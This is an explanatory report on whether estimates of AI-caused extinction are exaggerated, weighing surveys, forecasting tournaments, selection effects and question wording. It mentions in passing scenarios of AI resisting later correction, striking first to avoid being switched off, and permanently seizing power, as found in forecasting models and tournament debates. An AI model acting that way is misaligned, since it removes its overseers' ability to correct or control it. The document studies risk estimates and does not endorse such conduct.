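# Arguments that AI extinction probability estimates are exaggerated

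## Which estimates are disputed, and what would make one exaggerated?

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Most such estimates are based on two kinds of scenario. People might use very capable AI to make biological, chemical or other weapons, or they might lose control of a misaligned system, one with goals or behaviour its designers did not intend and would not want.

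The estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, at below 0.01% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the worry, at above 95%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%.

Critics dispute the high estimates for different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no known method can justify any of the estimates people quote to governments. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premises behind the high estimates. One of these, which he addresses in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that agents with very different goals will tend to seek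 the same means, such as power and resources. Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, distrusts long chains of informal argument and the social circle in which they circulate. Many superforecasters, generalists with a top record of accuracy on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions, have considered the same arguments and given far lower estimates.

### What counts as doom

Whether an estimate is exaggerated depends on which outcome it covers. Extinction is the death of every human. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future or of most of its potential. In the most often cited forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of all people within five years.

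Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, so nobody can coherently consider it the more likely of the two. Existential and global catastrophes only partly overlap. An AI could permanently take all power without killing anybody, which would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. A plague could kill two billion people and leave the rest to recover, which would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

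One participant in a 2023 forecasting study of AI risk gave a P(doom) of 20 to 30% but put the probability of literal extinction below 5%. Most of that P(doom) therefore covers outcomes in which some people survive. Quoting the larger figure as the probability that everyone dies exaggerates the forecaster's estimate at least fourfold, however good the forecaster's judgement is.

In that study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than usual. Besides extinction, it counted only a collapse that held the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Permanent AI rule over two billion people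 with a working economy would not have qualified, so the 0.12% estimate is not directly comparable with a P(doom) that includes such a future.

The size of the disagreement also depends on the severity of the event. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the same institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the danger from all causes together by 2100. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert (someone chosen for knowledge of a subject, not for a forecasting record) gave 20% for a catastrophe involving mass death and 6% for extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an event that kills very many people would kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*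 (2026) treats this as a claim that needs its own proof, because a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach every survivor.

Surveys tend to ask about extinction and disempowerment together. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who have published at leading machine-learning venues. The survey asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer in the latest round was 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round, rightly warns readers not to take this for a 10% chance of extinction.

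Respondents disagree about what a question covers when it combines extinction with disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work answered a question about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment". One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was fairly likely, but possibly not bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. Both answers went into the same median. Scholars also use the term P(doom) inconsistently. Growiec and Prettner first describe it as typically the probability of extinction within this century, but their formula for it also includes permanent disempowerment.

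### By when, and on what condition

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* misstated this as a chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", which has a little over three years left. The error matters because, if the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 3% over three.

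Other statements from the same weeks are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said approximately 50% and gave no date in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years in the absence of regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams's number is conditional on that absence, so his overall estimate could be much lower than 70% if he thinks a slowdown is likely. A critic who attacks 70% as a plain forecast is misreading his claim.

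Experts' estimates can vary widely with the date and scenario they are asked about. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP experts' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of a global catastrophe from AI. Assuming AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, their median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the medians for the same dates were 1%, 5% and 10%. A journalist could therefore accurately report either "less than one in a thousand" or "one in ten" from the same survey, depending on the date and scenario chosen.

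The commonest condition is "if anyone builds it", where "it" is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, or transformative AI (TAI), which could do all economically valuable work better than people can. If all the risk runs through TAI, then

P(doom) = P(TAI arrives) × P(doom, given that TAI arrives).

Growiec and Prettner work through an example with made-up probabilities. They assume a 0.5 probability that TAI arrives, 0.5 that it takes over the main decisions if it arrives, and 0.5 that it is misaligned if it takes over. If it is initially aligned, they assume a 0.5 probability that it resists later correction, which also ends badly in their model. P(doom) is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19%. Conditional on TAI arriving, the same assumptions give 37.5%.

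Estimates of extinction risk over a fixed period also depend on when the forecaster expects AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, supposing it comes before 2100. Someone with that view and someone who expects AGI in 2029 might agree entirely about how dangerous it would be, but one's risk estimate for the next ten years might still be many times the other's.

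### The estimates side by side

The table lists estimates roughly from lowest to highest, but they cover different events and dates, so a higher estimate does not always mean a more pessimistic view. Group figures are medians.

| Who | Event | Horizon | Date of estimate | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | "Doom", not further defined | None stated | None stated | Below 0.01% | Growiec and Prettner |
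| XPT superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2022 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | Global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | May–June 2026 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2022 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | Global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | May–June 2026 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
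| ESPAI respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None stated | December 2024 | 10% | Portfolio |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction from AI | Ten years | September 2026 | Above 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Safety leaders at the 2026 summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not specified | 2100 | February 2026 | 25% | Published survey results |
| Roman Yampolskiy | "Doom", not further defined | None stated | None stated | 99.99% | Axios |

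The figures for famous individuals deserve the least weight. Growiec and Prettner took theirs from a list kept by PauseAI, a campaign group, and give LeCun's estimate as 0% in their text but below 0.01% in their table. Axios gives no number for LeCun and reports only his view that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Growiec and Prettner give the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, as about 50%. Axios gives it as 10 to 20%, and reports him saying that people who give such numbers are just reporting a gut feeling.

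Most of the dispute is over the estimates in the middle of the table. Hardly anyone bases policy on 99.99%, but 10% recurs in surveys and in statements by company researchers and politicians. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the issue would be a top priority for society if one believed the risk was 10% over a few decades.

### Probabilities for things that happen once

The table records subjective probabilities, not frequencies. Each measures how strongly a person believes an outcome will happen, given what that person knows. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 40%, and anyone can check that by drawing repeatedly. These estimates can't be checked that way, because nobody can rerun the twenty-first century.

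Some people think this alone disqualifies the estimates. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He points out that everyone accepts that an expert may call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely". Landings on Pluto and in the Andromeda galaxy by then are also very unlikely, so listeners will want to know how unlikely she means. He argues that a percentage expresses the same judgement more precisely, without implying more knowledge than the speaker has. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin you suspect is biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled heads and tails at random. The percentage expresses how likely each outcome is, and you have to ask separately how much evidence lies behind it.

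Alexander then responds to the objection that AI is too poorly understood to estimate such probabilities. He agrees that people should treat these estimates as more tentative, but argues that someone with no knowledge at all should answer 50%. Since almost everyone finds that answer absurd here, he says, they must know something, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world.

The second half of that is right, but the first half is doubtful. Growiec and Prettner's hypothetical "radically agnostic" case also assigns 50%, but to each of four smaller questions instead of one big one, and the result is 19%. Ignorance doesn't determine a probability until someone decides how to divide up the possibilities, and people who know equally little can divide them differently. Alexander's argument doesn't need the 50%, though, because nobody really starts out knowing nothing.

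In the notes on further reading under their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they "largely agree" with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They object on empirical grounds that forecasts of AI extinction are extremely unreliable and lack justification, though they allow that this could change.

A subjective probability can be criticized even though the event will happen once or never. The outcome will settle little. If humanity survives to 2100, that will not refute someone who gave extinction a 10% chance, since they gave survival a 90% chance. Survival would count heavily against Yampolskiy's much higher estimate if that estimate had a date. We can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, whether events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time on questions that do resolve, and what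 evidence they left out. An estimate is exaggerated, in the only sense anyone can test, when it is higher than the evidence available to the forecaster can support.

### Too high, baseless, or unfit for policy

Critics bring three charges, often in one breath, and they need different proof.

Anyone who says an estimate is *too high* needs a reason to lower it, such as a false premise, a bias that pushes estimates upward, or a historical record that points to a smaller figure. The superforecasters only imply that an estimate is too high, by giving a smaller one themselves.

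Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize the method behind the estimates, which they say have no basis. An insurer can estimate accident risk from past drivers because there is a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one at hand. They see no reference class for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact, even though nobody has observed one, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using some physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters are left with hunches, and they find nothing in the forecasters' written reasons that makes those hunches more credible than anyone else's.

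Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates have no basis, the estimates are not necessarily too high. If someone draws "10%" out of a hat, the right number might be 0.1% or 40%. The same criticism applies to the superforecasters' 0.38% and every other estimate in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, saying that even the superforecasters' forecasts may be vast overestimates and that we cannot know for sure. They need further arguments to show that the estimates are inflated, and they give several, about who becomes a forecaster and what the scoring of forecasts rewards. In a footnote, they admit that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive and set them aside because they think the burden of evidence lies on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a sensible rule for governments, but it doesn't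 help determine whether 10% is above or below what the evidence supports.

The remaining objection, that the estimates *should not guide policy*, rests on a view of legitimate government. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burdens fall unevenly, as they would if it restricted the open release of AI models. This argument could hold even if an estimate of 10% were correct.

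Proving that an estimate is too high would not settle the policy question. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor describe similar reasoning but object to it. With billions of lives at stake, they argue, a 1% risk is enough to make drastic measures look worthwhile to anyone who multiplies probabilities by losses. Persuading such a person to lower their estimate from 10% to 1% may therefore not change which policies they support.

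Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can tell which policies raise it. They recommend policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also have to do some good if the danger is large.

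## Does the choice of whom to ask, and how, raise the estimates?

Critics argue that a selection effect inflates the best-known estimates, because the people who answer the surveys differ from those who don't. People who think AI might kill everyone have an unusually strong reason to work on AI safety. Those who think the idea is silly usually work on something else, so surveys of AI safety experts miss them. Surveys about P(doom) mostly go to AI researchers, safety researchers and forecasting enthusiasts, many of whom chose their subject partly because they already thought the stakes were high.

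The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 students hear the arguments about AI risk and form their own estimates, and the more worried students are more likely to join the field.

| Student's P(doom) | Students | Share who join | Members of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| 10% | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| 50% | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.3% | 43 |

The median student has a P(doom) of 1%, and the mean is 4.8%. Among the 43 who join the field, the median is 10% and the mean is about 27%. Nobody has changed their mind, learned anything or lied. A journalist who polled the field could accurately report that the typical expert puts the risk at 10%, but readers would wrongly assume that expertise had produced the number.

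Anyone who knew the joining rates could undo the distortion. Dividing 8 by 1%, 15 by 10% and 20 by 40% gives back the original 800, 150 and 50. In real surveys, nobody knows the rates. The field's average would still be closer to the truth than the students' average if the 50 most worried students had understood something that the others missed. Selection therefore removes a reason to defer to the higher average, but it doesn't show that the lower one is more accurate.

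### A survey of people who came because they were worried

The February 2026 survey of safety leaders is an especially clear example of a selected sample. The 59 respondents attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event, and let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

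The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's answer for an extremely bad outcome in the 2023 round of ESPAI, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The comparison is rough because the summit's question covered every cause of extinction, while ESPAI respondents had to assume that AI able to outdo people at every task would exist.

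Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. About one in ten ESPAI respondents put at least 25% on outcomes as bad as extinction, while about half of the summit's respondents put at least 25% on the separate question they were asked. If the attendees had come from a population with the same spread of opinion as ESPAI's respondents, people at or above 25% would have needed to be about nine times as likely to attend as people below it, to raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. That ratio is plausible for an event for people who have made existential risk their career, and it is well below the one in the invented example, where the most worried students were forty times as likely to join as the least worried.

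The organisers conceded most of this. They wrote that their respondents were self-selected and probably skewed towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. They added in a footnote that leaving out those who withheld consent introduced a further bias.

Some readers thought that this did not go far enough. One complained that the guest list leaned heavily towards a single circle, people in the effective altruism movement (which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) who work on AI risk from a few shared offices. The reader guessed that this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The reader objected to the sequence of inviting people partly because they agreed, giving them memos by the circle's most central members, polling them, and then announcing that leaders and key thinkers agree.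 An organiser accepted the description of the guest list as fair for such an event but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

Inviting a broader group would not necessarily have lowered the median. Another commenter wanted more leading dissenters from five other circles, including the PauseAI campaign and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose members tend to be more alarmed than the attendees. A third commenter noticed that the summit also lacked people on the other side, who worry about the harms AI does today but do not expect AGI soon. These people often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

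An earlier survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, had a similar difficulty. Its organiser sent the questions directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. A commenter found the results notably higher than all ten other estimates they compared them with, but warned that the comparison should be treated with great caution because the questions differed.

### Writing to everyone who published

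A survey can avoid self-selection into AI safety by asking everyone in a wider field, and ESPAI comes close to doing that. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered participants $50, after a pilot in which people replied noticeably more often when offered money.

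Nearly all the respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The effects ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst effect a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

Surveys of AI researchers sample people who chose the field. Someone who considers the technology a dead end is unlikely to publish on it, so AI researchers probably expect more of it than other scientists do. But they can expect AI to become powerful without expecting it to be lethal, and a researcher who thought the work might end the world would have a reason to leave. Self-selection could therefore push the average estimate either way.

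Members of the public offer a rough check, since they haven't chosen AI as a career. The Forecasting Research Institute put the XPT's questions to several hundred people recruited online. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says the public's median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, compared with 3% for the tournament's AI experts. This suggests that choosing AI as a career makes little difference to the estimate, although the public's 2% turned out to be very fragile.

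### The 85% who did not reply

Critics of ESPAI also worry that concerned researchers are keener to answer. Some have claimed that unconcerned researchers drop out when they reach the questions about extinction, or that only a handful of people answered those questions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to all of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The claims about dropping out and skipping are mistaken. AI Impacts gives most questions only to a random fraction of respondents to keep the survey short, so a small number of answers to a question does not mean that people refused to answer it. About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace works out the worst case, in which the missing people were the least concerned ones. The true medians would then lie at the 45th and 47.5th percentiles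 of the observed answers, and both are still 5%.

The estimates could also be biased if people who never started the survey held different views from those who did. Grace thinks few of them could have known it would ask about extinction, because the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and extinction first came up on the third page. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the share of safety researchers was probably no higher than roughly that. Response rates also differed between groups, but these differences did not always raise the estimates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so a representative sample would have included more of them and produced slightly higher estimates.

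Her best argument is about the respondents who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most. Such people are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about AI risk. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

This deals well with people who are especially keen to respond because they worry about AI, but less well with researchers who have thought about the subject, consider it nonsense and delete the email. Grace knows a few such researchers and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, which she thinks is too high. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited people to say why they were declining, and twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two of the twelve wanted to prevent consequences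 they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Asking non-respondents directly has yielded little before. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who surveyed AI researchers and philosophers in 2012 and 2013, wrote personally to a sample of those who hadn't responded, and three more people answered. Their replies gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to show much, and the comparison didn't cover how dangerous they thought AI would be.

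Researchers who didn't respond because they dismiss the risk could have changed the median if there were enough of them. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, so 42.2% gave less. For the median of everyone contacted to fall below 5%, just over 51% of non-respondents would have to be below 5%. If a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because they dismiss the risk, and the rest think like the respondents, then about 48% of non-respondents are below 5% and the median does not fall below 5%. If the share is two in twelve, as in the small 2024 sample, then about 52% of non-respondents are below 5% and the median is too.

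The claim that the median researcher gives "at least 5%" is therefore less secure than Grace suggests. A modest difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to overturn it, and nobody has measured that difference. But a median of 4% or 3% would not help the critics much. For the median to be a tiny fraction of 1%, most non-respondents would have to consider the risk practically nil, which would make them very unlike the colleagues who replied after barely thinking about the risk. And more than 1,500 published AI researchers did put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 5% or more, whatever the non-respondents believe.

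### Do people worry because they know more?

The facts behind the selection argument also fit a rival explanation, which is that people may dismiss AI risk because they haven't come across the arguments for it. If so, a survey of all AI researchers would include many uninformed answers and produce an estimate that is too low, while the people at the summit would be more worried because they had read the arguments.

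The most direct evidence for this is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey with 111 respondents, about two thirds of them academic researchers and about a tenth AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Many respondents did not know the safety terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (agents with different goals seeking the same means) or had only heard the name. (The abstract reports that only 21% "had heard of" it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The less familiar people were with the term, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Field found a similar pattern with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors).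 Among those who knew this term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The test also measured vocabulary, so some respondents may have understood the idea without knowing the term. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

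The correlation would also appear if concern came first. A worried researcher reads about the problem and learns the terms, and one who takes a job in AI safety uses them every day. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a fellowship programme that Field had taken part in. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also knew the safety terms better than the others did. A small group that is both very worried and very familiar with the terms can produce much of a weak correlation by itself. Only about 10% of those contacted responded, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

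To test which comes first, knowledge or worry, Field had each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. An experiment that small would detect only a large effect, and it does not show whether a year of study would do more.

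ESPAI has many more respondents but no random assignment. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret this, since thinking presumably improves predictions but worried people also think more. Even if thinking caused the entire difference, it would have added only four percentage points, far short of the summit's 25%.

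A more dramatic figure from the same survey is almost certainly an error. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. But in another table, the first group's median for that outcome is 5%, which would be impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. The first table also shows 41% of this group giving more than 10% to an extremely good outcome. Swapping the 71% and the 41% would make the figures consistent, including with the 38% of all respondents who gave a bad outcome at least 10%. The correct comparison is then probably 41% against 34%.

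In the XPT, superforecasters debated with AI experts who took the danger more seriously, which exposed them to the arguments for much longer than a five-minute reading would. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. Karger warns against reading much into these changes, because news at the time may have affected them. But if hearing the arguments made people much more worried, the superforecasters' estimate should have gone up. For now, Field's correlation is better evidence about who reads the literature on AI risk than about how reading it changes people's views.

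### Wordings, percentages and odds

A survey's wording can also change the answers, sometimes in a direction that makes no sense. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned each ESPAI respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction.

| Event in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
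| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Chance would seldom produce such a gap between the means of groups this large, and the medians in the 2022 round were also 5% and 10%. A plausible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People often judge a specific story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, because the specific one is easier to picture. Naming a mechanism in the question may therefore raise estimates.

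The choice of average also matters. The means in the table are about two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers, so people who want to make the risk look higher can report the mean.

Estimated dates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. On average, ESPAI's respondents gave an even chance that machines could outdo people at all *tasks* by 2047, but they didn't give even odds on the automation of all *occupations* until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. For the tasks question, some respondents were asked for the year in which the probability would reach a given level, and the others for the probability by a given year. The first group's answers put the even chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. These errors can carry over into any estimate of P(doom) by a given date.

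The largest effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. After participants had given their estimates, the researchers asked the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

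A critic can argue that people who say 2% have something far smaller in mind. Karger gives an example from a podcast in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her estimate. She said she had to be an optimist and offered about 15%. In ordinary speech, a small percentage can be a polite way of saying "probably not", and an average of such answers may not measure anyone's considered belief.

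AI Impacts replies that this can't explain ESPAI's results. Somebody who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a minuscule number. The second point is a good one. The first is weakened by the public's estimate for extinction from any cause, which was exactly 5% before it fell sharply. Quantitative training may keep AI researchers from answering the same way, as Grace and her colleagues suggest, but that is a guess.

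The low answers are unreliable too. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks these people either are badly calibrated or only want to say that the risk is very low and will use whatever number does that. In either case, 1 in 30 million does not measure what they believe. The experiment shows that the public has no stable number in mind, but not whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to what the evidence supports.

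Examples don't always lower an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning, and she raised her guess to one in 70,000. The answer, according to Karger, is around one in 50,000. One guess is only an anecdote, but it suggests choosing between formats by testing them on rare events whose frequency is known. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind, and early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers.

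When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not yet shown the list of rare events to experts or superforecasters. He thought the sharp fall in the public's estimates should make anyone who relies on either group's estimates more cautious, because the public's had started out much the same.

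## Do forecasters with proven records give lower estimates, and should they be trusted?

Researchers who suspect that AI specialists chose their field because AI already worried them can instead survey people chosen for their forecasting accuracy. The term "superforecaster" comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 20 years of research into who predicts world events well. Superforecasters draw on many kinds of information and train themselves to avoid common biases. In the XPT, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about an eighth of the AI experts'. Narayanan and Kapoor trust neither group much, but they write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they would rely on the superforecasters if they had to choose, because specialists did worse than trained forecasters in past research.

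This argument assumes that skill at predicting elections and wars a year or two ahead carries over to predicting human survival over most of a century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who were behind the tournament, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters would learn only slowly how accurate they had been and because it is hard to find short-run events that can stand in for the long-run ones.

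### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related fields. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses the two numbers, though her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts with written reasons, then revised both in discussion with a team. Each team summarised its main arguments in writing. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

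The institute could check short-run forecasts against events, but it had no practical way to pay forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to pay. For dates after 2030 it therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and the other superforecasters would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers. Their own forecast did not affect this score, so someone who put extinction from AI at 10% could still score very well by correctly predicting that the experts would say 3% and the superforecasters 0.5%.

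The method is supposed to reward careful thought about the question itself. If effort brings people closer to the truth and the other participants are also making an effort, each participant can best predict the others' answers by carefully working out their own. When researchers tried the method on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result but doubt that it extends to AI. They argue that effort can't bring people closer to the truth when there is hardly any evidence to find, and that the easiest way to score well is then to guess what sort of people the other participants are. They also expect the published medians from 2022 to anchor answers in any later tournament of this kind, so the answers could converge without anyone having learned anything.

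These were the final medians for AI. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

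The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The two groups' estimates were therefore proportionally closer for later dates.

In the teams' summaries, the doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that millions of people live in places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that humans would fight back. The worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, among other means, and might need to succeed only once. They also argued about whether an AI would have a motive, since it might strike first to avoid being switched off, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

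Hadshar reports that superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction by 2100 when a follow-up survey asked them to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median among the 78 who replied rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median among the experts who replied rose from 2% to 6%. The whole increase could come from the wording, because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The survey therefore may not show that a good part of the superforecasters' low estimates came from doubting that AGI was near.

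Superforecasters treated AI risk as a priority despite their low estimates. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined having $50 billion to distribute in a world that spent nothing on these risks.

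### Disagreement inside each group

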